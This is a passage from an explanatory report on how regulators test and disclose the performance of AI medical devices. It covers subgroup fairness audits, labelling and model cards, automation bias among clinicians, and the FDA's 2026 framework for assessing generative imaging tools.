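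This doesn't contradict the findings of Omar and colleagues, who looked at recommended care. A model can make the same diagnosis for a rich and a poor patient and still recommend a scan for only one of them. The result also doesn't show that the models read everyone's scans equally well, since the images were the same in all eight versions. Testing a multimodal model for bias requires both changing the patient descriptions and using real images from each group. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper also includes subgroups in its ideas for testing generative devices.

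### What manufacturers publish

*Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (Salih, Díaz and colleagues, 2026) is the latest audit of FDA summaries. The team searched 1,105 summaries from 2021 to 2025 for terms such as "fairness" and "bias", and checked by hand whether each mention came with real evidence. After excluding 586 summaries for lack of relevant evidence, they found evidence on fairness in 130 of the remaining 519 (25%), usually results for different groups of patients. The share rose from 12.8% in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025.

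The 25% figure is high because it leaves out the excluded summaries. The share of all 1,105 summaries is 12%. However, the team may have missed some summaries that gave results by sex without mentioning bias, because the search terms did not include "subgroup", "sex" or "age". The team checked summaries without any of the search terms by hand, which should have limited the problem.

Reporting who took part in a test is more common than reporting how well the device worked for them. Almarie and colleagues found that 43.5% of the summaries for 168 devices authorised in 2024 gave the patients' sex, and 15.5% gave race or ethnicity. An earlier review of devices authorised from 1995 to 2023 found race or ethnicity in only 3.6%. Researchers found no public information about the training or validation data for half of 24 authorised devices for Alzheimer's disease and related dementias, according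 to AuntMinnie's *Data transparency is lacking for FDA-cleared Alzheimer's AI technology*.

The scientific literature fills few of these gaps. Walston and colleagues reviewed 545 studies of radiology products on the market. Only 77 gave both patient numbers and results by sex, age or race, and only eight did so for race or ethnicity. Newer studies were not clearly better, and manufacturer-sponsored studies were not clearly better or worse. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no published results by age, sex or ethnicity for any product it covered in Japan.

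### Should regulators set a maximum gap?

A limit on the performance gap between patient groups would be simple to explain and enforce. It would also protect patients, who rarely choose the software that reads their scans. But a regulator would first have to decide which performance measure the limit applies to, since a device usually can't equalise all of them across groups.

A limit could also reward manufacturers for making a device worse. If a device detects 95% of cases in men and 88% in women, its maker could meet a five-point limit by lowering detection in men to 92%, without helping any women. Yang and colleagues warned in a 2024 paper that enforcing equal error rates often has this "leveling down" effect.

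Sample size is another obstacle. If a device passed whenever the measured gap in sensitivity between men and women was not statistically significant, a manufacturer could improve its chances by testing very few women. The regulator could instead ask for proof that the true gap is below five percentage points. But even if sensitivity were 90% in both groups, the manufacturer would need about 560 diseased patients in each to have an 80% chance of proving this. Recruiting that many is feasible for men and women with a common disease but not for small ethnic groups or rare diseases.

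Disclosure takes much less work. A manufacturer that follows the FDA's draft already has the subgroup results, and could publish them with the number of diseased patients and the confidence interval for each group. The audits suggest that most manufacturers won't do this voluntarily, so regulators should require it. A hospital with many elderly patients could then check the results for that age group, or see that too few elderly patients were tested to judge how well the device works for them.

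Disclosure isn't enough if a device harms a group, because a hospital may overlook the result or have no better product to buy. Regulators should therefore also require evidence that no major group does worse with the device than without it. Suppose doctors find 65% of fractures in one group without the software and 75% with it, while in another group they go from 80% to 92%. Both groups benefit, even though the gap between them grows from 15 to 17 points. A strict limit on the gap could keep this device off the market, but a requirement that no group does worse would not.

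Such a rule would require reader studies to include enough patients from each major group. For most devices, those groups could be both sexes and a few broad age bands. Data on smaller groups could follow once the device is in use.

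## What must doctors and patients be told about the tool?

A manufacturer can test its software separately in men and women, send the results to the FDA and never show them to a hospital. Lui and Wang (2026), in *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, point out that what manufacturers submit, what the FDA reviews and what the public can read are not the same. If a public summary gives no results for women, the FDA may still have seen some.

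"Transparency" can mean that the regulator sees the manufacturer's evidence, that doctors and hospitals get the information they need to use the device well, or that someone can explain how the model reached a particular answer (usually called explainability). The FDA may hold a complete file on a program whose buyers can't find out its sensitivity, and a hospital with every test result may still not know why the program flagged a particular scan. According to Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026), the FDA has proposed confidential files for generative devices, in which developers of foundation models could describe their models to the agency. Doctors would not see these files.

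### Labels and public summaries

A device's labelling includes its manual and any other written material that comes with it. Under US law, it must give the intended user, whether a layperson or a licensed practitioner, directions for using the device safely. In its January 2025 draft guidance, the FDA recommends that manufacturers of AI-enabled devices state in the labelling that the device uses AI and explain its inputs, what its output means and how much it does on its own. The FDA also recommends that they describe the training and test data and report accuracy with confidence intervals, including results for important patient groups, sites and types of equipment.

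Some of the recommended items would help users avoid mistakes that are otherwise hard to notice. A hospital's records and a manufacturer's software may both have a field called "sex", but one may mean sex at birth and the other the sex that patients report. If a hospital can change the threshold for flagging a scan, its doctors need to be able to see which threshold is in use. If the training data included only a few patients with a rare form of a disease, a doctor should know that when the software suggests that diagnosis.

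People outside the hospital mostly have to rely on the public summary. A 510(k) summary must have enough detail to explain why the FDA found the device substantially equivalent to its predicate. The draft recommends adding the type of model, the size and sources of the datasets, the patients' demographics, how the manufacturer kept test data separate, and any plans for updates. Manufacturers can leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

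The FDA also warns that telling users about a serious risk may not be enough to control it. If software misses many cancers in young women, a warning in the manual won't help patients whose doctors haven't read it.

### The FDA's example model card

A model card is a short, structured description of a machine-learning model. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, a study from a European research network, compares such documentation to the leaflet in a box of medicine and notes that model cards are not yet widely used. The FDA's draft includes an example model card but doesn't require manufacturers to use it.

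| Part of the card | What the manufacturer enters |
|---|---|
| Device information | Name, version, date and type of model |
| Regulatory status | Authorisation status and file number, if the card appears outside the public summary |
| Description | Intended users and use, instructions, benefits, place in clinical work, inputs and outputs, degree of automation |
| Performance and limitations | Accuracy with 95% intervals, reproducibility, known biases and failures, patients poorly represented in the data, supporting studies |
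| Risk management | Possible harms, how a hospital can test the device locally, monitoring and updates |
| Development | Source, type, amount and quality of the training data |

The FDA filled in a card for its fictional Disease X software, which screens heart recordings. According to the card, the software's performance is less certain for people under 40 because only 10% of the people in the training and test data were that young. Each hospital also begins with a one-month trial on some of its patients.

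But the card gives a positive predictive value of 55.3% without stating next to it that 20% of the test patients had the disease. A doctor at a screening clinic, where the disease may be much rarer, could wrongly expect most positive results to be correct. The card also has no figure for reproducibility, and the results by race, age and hospital appear only elsewhere in the summary. If the FDA keeps this example in the final guidance, it should put the prevalence next to the predictive value.

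*SMART*, a proposed documentation card for clinical AI, has separate fields for what a developer claims and what an evaluation has confirmed. Its example card lists a claimed AUC of 0.78 and marks the validated results as pending. A buyer could see from the card which figures are unconfirmed.

### The joint principles and Article 13

In June 2024, the American and Canadian regulators and MHRA, the UK medicines and devices regulator, published joint, non-binding principles on transparency. *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (MHRA, 2024) covers who needs information, why, what they need, and where, when and how they should get it. The audience includes the people who operate a device and the patients whose care involves one. Under the principles, users should be told about updates promptly, and a warning on the screen during a risky step may help more than the same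 warning in a manual. Manufacturers should explain the basis of an output when that information is available and easy to understand.

Article 13 of the AI Act will be binding on most AI-enabled devices from August 2028, unless the reform now before the European Parliament removes it. Manufacturers will have to design a device so that its users can interpret the output and use it appropriately. They must also supply clear instructions that cover:

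- the intended purpose and the tested levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity
- foreseeable circumstances that could reduce performance or create risks
- performance in specific groups of people and information about the data, where appropriate
- any technical features that help explain the output, where applicable
- human oversight, maintenance, planned changes and the use of logs

Most of this resembles the FDA's draft. Because of the words "where applicable," Article 13 doesn't require every model to explain its output. It also doesn't require manufacturers to publish the instructions, so a hospital comparing products may have to ask each company for them before it buys.

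Patients are entitled to much less information. The FDA's draft counts them as users if they operate a device, interpret its output or make decisions based on it, and recommends giving those users written material at a suitable reading level. A patient whose X-ray is analysed by a fracture detector in an emergency department does none of these things. Article 13 of the AI Act covers what the hospital must be told. Other parts of the Act require organisations to tell people about some high-risk systems, and can entitle them to an explanation, but only for the separate list of sensitive uses, which includes emergency triage but not ordinary diagnostic software.

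So a patient may never learn that software helped read their scan, unless the hospital chooses to tell them or another law requires it to. That seems acceptable if a radiologist reads every image anyway. It's harder to defend for a product like IDx-DR, which can diagnose an eye disease without a doctor interpreting the image.

### What buyers can find out

Salih and colleagues, whose audit found little public evidence on fairness, also looked for evidence on five other properties in FDA summaries from 2021 to 2025. Of the 519 summaries they kept, 57.6% had evidence on robustness, 8.3% on traceability (such as records that let someone audit the model) and 3.5% on explainability. None had evidence on all six properties. Of all 1,105 summaries, including those they excluded, 714 (65%) had no evidence on any of the six.

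The explainability figure may be too low because the team counted highlighted areas of an image as evidence but didn't search for words such as "heatmap" or "highlight". The trend in usability is more worrying, as the share of summaries with evidence on matters such as how clinicians work with the device fell from 36.2% to 16.2% over the period. The share with evidence on at least three properties did not clearly improve.

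Even basic accuracy figures are often missing. Almarie and colleagues found both sensitivity and specificity in only 49 of 168 summaries for devices authorised in 2024 (29.2%), although some types of device don't need these measures. They also cite a review in which nearly a fifth of AI devices on the US market were advertised as having abilities that their FDA clearance didn't cover. A hospital that relies on the advertising could therefore use a device for something the regulator never assessed.

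*A trustworthy AI reality-check* scored the documentation of 14 AI products, including well-known imaging tools, against a list of transparency questions. Scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%. All 14 products had documentation describing their inputs and outputs, but only five disclosed where the training data came from, and only two gave details of the instruments or devices. A hospital with Philips mammography machines would need those device details to judge whether a breast-screening tool suits its machines.

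Hospitals don't always fill these gaps with their own tests. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of AI in hospitals, cites two surveys. In one, 47.4% of hospitals had not assessed the accuracy of their AI, and in the other, about 29% of hospitals using AI had not done so.

Adding more fields to a form may not solve the problem. Lui and Wang suggest that a summary full of technical detail can look complete while leaving out what a reader needs to challenge it, though they present this as an untested hypothesis. They want manufacturers to name the patients, sites and equipment they did not assess, which is a good idea because readers are much more likely to notice "Not tested in children" than a missing row for children.

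### Will the doctor catch the mistake?

Article 14 of the AI Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The Article also requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias.

A doctor who can override a wrong answer still has to recognise that it's wrong. The most striking evidence that this is difficult comes from an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

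| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time. But the researchers had invented the suggestions, and a real product that was wrong on 30% of mammograms would probably lose its users' trust. The figures also don't show how well the radiologists would have done alone.

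*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) makes that comparison for a different diagnostic task. On cases where the AI was inaccurate, clinicians were right 63% of the time alone and 53% with the AI. Accuracy recovered to 62% with a version that withheld its prediction in some cases, but this version led clinicians to miss more disease, perhaps because they took the lack of a prediction as reassurance.

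Other recent experiments found smaller effects. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, found automation bias in about 7% of cases. Time pressure seemed to make the resulting errors worse. It did not make the bias more frequent, though there may have been too few cases to tell. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of the researchers' own model. Pathologists became less accurate with AI in only 32 readings (0.6%), and in 12 of those they had adopted the model's error.

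The 0.6% is a share of all readings, including the many in which the model made no error to catch. The percentages imply roughly 5,300 readings. If the model was wrong in 5% of them, the 12 adopted errors would be about one in 22 of its mistakes. That rate is still reassuring, but much higher than 12 in 5,300. Studies of automation bias should always report how often clinicians made errors when the AI was wrong.

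Experience seems to help. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast imaging decisions, more training was strongly protective (an odds ratio of 0.09), but the study involved only 20 residents and used written cases instead of images. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions on a labelling task. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work and when they had a more favourable view of AI. A radiologist who has to open a separate window and type a reason for rejecting each mark may be less likely to reject a wrong one.

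Automation bias doesn't mean that a tool does more harm than good. Suppose it raises doctors' accuracy by five percentage points when it is right and lowers it by ten when it is wrong. If *e* is the share of cases it gets wrong, the average change in accuracy is

$$5(1-e) - 10e = 5 - 15e$$

which is positive as long as the tool is wrong in fewer than a third of cases. Doctors can also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. *AI Consilium* (2026), in a survey of earlier research, describes a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4, a model several generations old, did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well alone. In a 2026 trial, AI did improve doctors' performance, but doctors with AI were again not clearly better than the AI by itself.

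Human oversight is a weak safeguard unless someone has tested it with the specific product. A reader study reports a tool's average effect, which can hide the harm on cases the tool gets wrong. Manufacturers could measure that harm separately without collecting new data. For example, BoneView's maker could take the fractures its software missed and count how many the clinicians in its reader study found without the software but missed with it. Notified bodies should ask for this figure as evidence under Article 14. A paragraph about automation bias in the manual tells doctors about the problem, but there's little reason to think it would stop them making the mistake.

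### Should the tool have to explain itself?

Many doctors want reasons as well as results, because they are responsible for the patient and can't check a score alone against what they know. Similarly, according to the joint principles, knowing the basis of an output helps users assess it critically. The FDA's exclusion for clinical decision support depends on the same idea. According to the review of AI in hospitals, opaque reasoning can also lower clinicians' confidence in a tool that gives reliable results, so a good product may go unused.

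Explanations can also expose shortcuts. If a pneumonia model relies on the metal token that one hospital puts on its X-rays, an accuracy test at that hospital would not reveal this, but a picture of the areas that most influenced the model's score might.

An explanation can be persuasive but wrong. The FDA accepts that it may not be possible to explain a deep neural network well enough for users to fully understand why it made a recommendation. Developers therefore use approximations, such as a heatmap that colours the parts of an image that influenced the result. A heatmap may highlight the correct area of a lung even though the model has misidentified what is there. The FDA warns that explanation tools "could also significantly mislead users" if developers don't design and test them well.

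Experiments support the warning. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate this effect. In another study it cites, explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, also concludes that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

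Language models make this problem harder because they can write a fluent justification for almost any answer. The model generates that justification as further output, and it need not describe how the model reached its answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that such confident language increases automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly.

Explanations are most useful when they help a doctor check the answer. If a program draws a box around a suspected fracture, the doctor can look at that part of the bone. If it cites a guideline, the doctor can read the guideline. A heatmap or a general statement about the patient's risk is much harder to check.

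Manufacturers should therefore test an explanation as they would any other feature. They could show clinicians correct and incorrect outputs, with and without the explanation, and count how many of each the clinicians accept. A good explanation would lead clinicians to reject more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. Asking whether they trust the device more isn't enough. The FDA's draft cites research in which transparency information more than doubled people's willingness to use a device, but that is a benefit only if the device works well.

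Few products have public evidence of this kind, so demonstrated accuracy in the intended patients, with the intended users, is the better safeguard for now. Regulators shouldn't accept an explanation in place of evidence of accuracy, or reject a well-tested device because nobody can fully explain its model. Developers should still use heatmaps and similar methods to look for shortcuts before release, when they have time to investigate what they find, as a doctor in a busy emergency department usually doesn't.

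## How could a generative or multimodal device be assessed before approval?

A tool that drafts a full chest X-ray report is much harder to test than a fracture detector, because its report covers dozens of questions instead of one. Aidoc, for example, is developing a tool that would draft preliminary reports covering more than 100 findings (Reuter, 2026, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*). The FDA set out its ideas for assessing generative devices in an August 2026 discussion paper, which has no legal force.

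### Why the usual test breaks down

If a tool checks for 100 findings, each of which may be present or absent, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations. Most never occur in real patients, but a test may still include few cases of each rare finding. If one X-ray in 200 shows a collapsed lung, a test on 2,000 X-rays will include about ten such cases. A tool that detects nine of the ten has a measured sensitivity of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 60% to 98%. The manufacturer can add more X-rays of collapsed lungs, but it would have to do the same for dozens of other rare findings.

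Varying output creates a different problem, because running a tool once per image doesn't show whether it makes the same errors each time. A consistent tool might miss the same 10 of every 100 collapsed lungs on every run, while an erratic one might mention any given collapsed lung in nine attempts out of ten. Both would score about 90% if the manufacturer ran them once per X-ray, and only repeated runs on the same images could distinguish them. The difference matters because the manufacturer could run the erratic tool twice and keep every finding, which would cut its misses to about 1% if the attempts were independent, whereas running the consistent tool twice would not reduce its misses. Keeping every finding from the erratic tool would also let through more false alarms.

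Assessors then have to score the draft reports, which is hard because two correct reports on the same X-ray can differ. One radiologist might write that it shows nothing acute, while another lists six normal structures. Comparing the draft word by word with a radiologist's report doesn't solve this, because "there is a collapsed lung" and "there is no collapsed lung" differ by only one word.

An FDA scientist told the agency's advisers in November 2024 that open-ended inputs and outputs also make it hard to define a product's intended use, according to RAPS. By August 2026, the FDA had accepted that its usual approach might not work for these devices. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical".

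### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a paper with 26 questions, on August 18, 2026, and took comments until October 19. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. The FDA leaves open whether current law would allow the approaches it describes. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) thinks the ideas for testing before sale fit existing processes, but some of the monitoring ideas may need new powers.

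Covington warns that formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA published an earlier discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance documents followed years later.

Under the approach the FDA is considering, a manufacturer would first assess the risk of each generative function, then run a set of benchmarks and confirm the results in clinical conditions. Riskier functions would need more evidence.

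### The risk grid

The FDA's grid has two axes. The first is how independently the function acts, and the second is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. At the lowest level of independence, the function gives information without directing anyone, as a cardiovascular risk score does. At the next level, the information directs an action, such as seeking emergency care. Functions at the level above that act under a clinician's supervision, and those at the top act entirely on their own.

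Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the fullest public account of the FDA's paper, gives the agency's examples of how risk varies with use. When software only supplies information, advice to use hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash is low risk, but advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain or how to adjust an insulin dose is high risk. When software acts autonomously, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than starting the orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke.

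A manufacturer can't lower a device's position on the grid just by choosing careful words. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an output can direct action without containing "should" or "recommend". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. The FDA would also consider how a conversation could realistically develop, since a chat that begins with general facts about diabetes may end with a recommended dose.

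The same output may also carry a different risk for a patient than for a professional, or for a generalist than for a specialist, according to the law firm WSGR in *FDA Introduces a Potential Review Architecture for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Some measurements are risky even though they don't tell anyone what to do, because the user cannot check them.

For software that tells people whether to seek care, the FDA is considering both the harm of missing people who need care and the harm of sending people who don't. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about chest pain and 50 of them need emergency treatment. A chatbot that sends everyone to hospital would get a perfect score on a test that counted only missed emergencies, even though 950 of those people didn't need to go.

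The grid is a sensible way to think about risk, but manufacturers can't yet tell from it what they need to do. Covington points out that the FDA has not said how much evidence it would require for each region, or how the regions relate to device classes I to III.

### An X-ray reporting tool on the grid

Suppose a company builds a reporting tool on another developer's multimodal model. The tool drafts a report from a chest X-ray and the patient's earlier reports, and a radiologist edits and signs it.

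A draft that only describes findings is probably non-directive information, but it directs action if it adds that the patient needs a CT scan today. Either way, it belongs towards the severe end of the other axis, because a missed collapsed lung can kill. The radiologist can at least look at the image and disagree. The same tool would be riskier if the company sold it to family doctors who rarely read X-rays. If a hospital let the tool issue reports on normal X-rays with no radiologist involved, it would be close to the riskiest corner of the grid.

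Lenz compares the two axes to the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971, the standard for device risk management. By this comparison, less oversight means a higher probability of harm. But oversight lowers that probability only if the supervising doctor catches the errors, and in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, even very experienced radiologists usually followed wrong suggestions.

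### Ten elements to test

The FDA uses "benchmarking" to mean reusable tests, run outside the clinic, that measure a device at one point in time. A manufacturer can use published tests or develop its own for its product. The paper lists ten elements that a benchmark could cover, depending on the device's intended use and risk. The first two columns below follow Innolitics' account, and the third applies each element to the imagined X-ray tool.

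| Element | What testers would examine | Example for the X-ray tool |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies | Speed of escalation, false reassurance, too many or too few alerts | Puts a collapsed lung at the top of the draft |
| Staying within scope | Resistance to manipulation, without refusing proper requests | Declines to suggest a drug dose |
| Calibration and deferral | Admitting uncertainty | Reports that a blurred image can't rule out pneumonia |
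| Knowledge and task fidelity | Agreement with current guidelines | Gives the right follow-up for a small lung nodule |
| Gathering and analysing information | Complete lists of possible causes, no premature conclusions | Keeps looking after finding the pneumonia |
| Quantitative analysis | Doses, units, implausible values | Measures the nodule in millimetres, not centimetres |
| Communication | Clarity, empathy, language that invites over-reliance | Writes a report the referring doctor can't misread |
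| Robustness and reproducibility | Repeated runs, reworded inputs, long conversations | Lists the same findings on every run |
| Subgroup performance | Results by demographics, dialect, literacy | Detects disease equally well in young women and old men |
| Agentic competence | Safe planning, spotting tool errors, human approval before irreversible steps | Waits for approval before ordering a CT scan |

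The last element applies only to agents, meaning systems that plan and carry out several steps or use other software. The version that only drafts reports could be assessed without it.

Most of this goes well beyond what BoneView's maker had to test. For example, a fracture detector can't be prompted to give medication advice. But a long list of elements could make a weak device look good. Suppose the scoring rubric for a report has 20 items, one of which is a collapsed lung. A draft that gets everything else right scores 95%, even though it misses the one finding that could kill the patient that day. The manufacturer would need to set separate limits for dangerous errors instead of averaging them with errors in spelling and tone.

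As with other devices, manufacturers would set their methods and pass marks in advance. They would also base their rubrics on guidelines or expert validation. Whoever judges the answers, whether a person or a language model, should be independent of both the manufacturer and the developer of the model being tested. Using a language model as the judge would also raise separate questions about validity.

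The tests would apply to "the final user-facing device, as configured", not just to the foundation model. This is probably the most important rule in the paper, because the company behind the X-ray tool makes many choices that can change the result. It writes hidden instructions for the model, chooses which old reports it can see, adds filters and designs the screen on which the radiologist reads the draft. Two companies could therefore build products on the same model, only one of which is safe. According to WSGR, benchmark results for the foundation model alone are unlikely to show that a device built on it is competent.

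### Confirming the results in the clinic

A device that does well on prepared cases may still fail with real patients and busy staff. The FDA therefore describes five ways to confirm benchmark results, in rising order of rigour and of patients' exposure to the device:

- In a retrospective evaluation, the manufacturer runs the device on data from past patients, and may add synthetic cases where real ones are scarce.
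- In a shadow deployment, the device runs in a working clinic, but the staff don't see its output.
- In standardised patient interactions, trained actors play patients and talk to the device.
- In clinician adjudication, doctors judge the device's output on real cases, sometimes without knowing where it came from.
- In a prospective study, which may be a randomised trial, clinicians or patients use the device and researchers record what happens.

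Not every device would need a prospective study. Actors playing patients would be useful for testing a symptom chatbot but not the X-ray tool, which doesn't interact with patients. The tool's maker could first test it on past X-rays, including many with rare and dangerous findings, and then run it in several hospitals without showing clinicians the results, to measure how well it performs on ordinary images.

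Those two steps would not test how the drafts affect radiologists. Nobody sees the drafts in a shadow deployment, so it can't show whether radiologists would accept a false "lungs clear" that they would never have written themselves. The FDA recognises that it may be right to measure how the human and the AI perform as a team. For a drafting tool, that means comparing the reports radiologists sign with and without a draft, and counting the draft's errors that remain in the signed report. A reader study can do this with archived images and no risk to patients, so it seems a reasonable minimum, as it is for fracture detectors.

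How many reports would such a study need? The FDA asks the public this question too. Part of the answer is arithmetic. If testers examine *n* reports and find no dangerous errors, the highest error rate *p* still compatible with that result at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 300 reports contain no dangerous errors, the true rate of such errors could still be 1%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, testers would need about 3,000 reports with no dangerous errors. Even at 0.1%, a tool that drafts a million reports a year would make 1,000 dangerous errors, which radiologists would have to catch. Running the tool ten times on each of 300 X-rays would not replace testing it on 3,000 patients, because each image is just as difficult on every run.

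The manufacturer also needs something to compare the tool with. For open-ended answers, the FDA suggests a panel of clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care, or "a median clinician in practice". It also asks whether the tool should sometimes be compared with the care a patient would otherwise get, which might be a delayed specialist review or no care.

The choice of comparator could decide whether a device passes. In a hypothetical study of an X-ray tool, a same-day CT scan provides the true answer. The tool misses a serious finding in 4% of patients, the expert panel in 2%, the median radiologist in 5%, and an emergency doctor working alone at night in 8%. The tool does better than everyone except the panel. A small hospital without a night-time radiologist might reasonably want it, while a specialist chest hospital might do worse with it. The best comparator is therefore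 whoever would read the X-ray if the hospital didn't buy the tool, and the label should state who the comparator was in the study.

### Should regulators examine AI like a doctor?

The FDA calls its approach competency-based and says it was inspired "at a high level" by how human clinicians are assessed and licensed. Innolitics lists three publications that the agency cites: an article by Patel and Blumenthal in *JAMA Health Forum* (2026), a licensing framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel in *JAMA* (2026), and a paper by Freyer and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* (2025). According to Eglovitch, the FDA notes that two recent studies found generative AI "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for existing device rules. The studies instead proposed a system modelled on medical training, with licensing exams, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting.

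The argument is somewhat persuasive. Examiners test a sample of a doctor's knowledge and skills, watch the doctor work under supervision, and infer that the doctor can handle cases the exam left out. Regulators would need to make a similar inference about a device with unlimited inputs, because they can't test every input.

But the inference works for doctors partly because human abilities tend to go together. An examiner needn't check that a candidate who can explain heart failure also knows left from right. A model may explain heart failure very well and still put the enlarged heart on the wrong side of the chest. A popular device can also repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it, whereas a doctor's blind spot harms only that doctor's patients. These are reasons to test a device more thoroughly than a doctor, and to include simple tasks that human exams leave out.

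The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) objects to the word "competency". The business federation argues that the word implies a general, human-like ability, and wants the FDA to test specific tasks within the intended use. It suggests tasks such as gathering information from the patient, identifying suitable treatments and recognising when to escalate. These look very much like the FDA's own elements, which a manufacturer would also choose by intended use, so the practical disagreement is smaller than it sounds. But the Chamber has a point about the word, because a company could advertise that its product had passed the FDA's competency assessment, and patients might take that to mean it was as good as a doctor.

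Lenz makes the more serious criticism that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially what device engineers already call verification and validation, and that new names may confuse manufacturers who have to fit them into existing quality systems. More importantly, a pass mark should come from the design requirements, which set out what the device must do. The FDA doesn't explain how to write these requirements for a product whose output varies and which may keep changing. Without them, a manufacturer could choose its pass marks after seeing what its model can achieve.

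### What the comments asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *AMA outlines path forward for FDA oversight of genAI in medicine*, the American Medical Association (AMA) called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. Groups representing health care providers wanted developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices. They argued that developers are best equipped to evaluate them, Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*.

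The company should be responsible for the tests before sale, because it can measure how often the model invents a finding, which a radiologist who signs 100 drafts a day can't do. Hospitals would still need their own local checks.

The Chamber, whose members include device makers and developers of foundation models, supports the two axes but wants clear criteria and worked examples for placing a device on them. It argues that similar products could otherwise be placed differently. It also worries that if a small difference in description moves a product across a boundary and brings a much heavier burden, companies will design their products around the boundary instead of the risk. Europe's Rule 11 already has this weakness, since software that prioritises brain scans can fall into a lower class than software that makes a diagnosis from them.

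The Chamber's argument about patients is less persuasive. It asks the FDA not to presume that a product is riskier just because patients use it, and contrasts a tool that collects points for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication. These tools do differ in risk, but the grid can already distinguish them. The FDA's concern is that patients often can't tell when an answer is wrong. For example, someone who started insulin last week may inject a suggested dose that a diabetes nurse may recognize as ten times too high.

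After the 2024 advisory meeting, the device makers' lobby AdvaMed argued that the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated routes to market (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI*). Aidoc's chief executive told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that specific guidance would be helpful but not critical. But a partner at the law firm Honigman said that "No one really wants to be the guinea pig", so many other companies were staying with products that need no FDA review.

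Generation Patient, an advocacy group for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive it wanted more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, whether or not companies market them for health. The proposals in the FDA's paper cover only products that count as medical devices, so even a strict version would not apply to general chatbots.

### Has the FDA already authorised a generative device?

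Public accounts conflict. In September 2026 the government answered no, but Innolitics reports that the agency cleared a product from UpDoc (K253281) on December 23, 2025. The product uses a large language model under a clinician's supervision.

The disagreement is probably about what counts as generative. Innolitics describes UpDoc's product as having "a deterministic protocol on the inside", meaning that the language model handles the conversation with the patient and fixed rules determine the medical result. Testers can check those rules as they would in any older program, though the model could still mishear a patient or explain an instruction badly. If the FDA reserves "generative" for devices whose medical output comes from the model, both accounts can be true. MedTech Dive's broader statement that no device on the market uses generative AI "in a regulated way" is then misleading, because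 the language model is part of a product the FDA reviewed.

UpDoc's clearance shows that a company can get a language model through 510(k) review by limiting it to a narrow task. It gives little indication of how the FDA would judge a model that writes its own diagnosis.

Other companies use foundation models without free-form output. In September 2026, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) reported the 510(k) clearance of chest X-ray software derived from such a model. The software detects and locates abnormalities such as lung nodules, so testers can score it much as they would BoneView.

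Tools that draft whole reports have so far received only breakthrough status. They include one from Aidoc and one from a subsidiary of the radiology company Radiology Partners. Harrison.ai's tool has had the status since November 2026, according to the company's announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). One of these tools may well become the first device with free-form medical output to receive authorisation, because radiologists can check the drafts and reader studies are a familiar way to test them.

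Some patients may use generative devices before the FDA authorises them, because its TEMPO pilot lets selected companies collect data from real use first. According to MedTech Dive, one participant is Limbic, whose AI voice agent provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone. Therapy for someone in distress could rank high for consequences on the FDA's grid, so the pilot needs careful supervision.

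### South Korea, Britain and the World Health Organization

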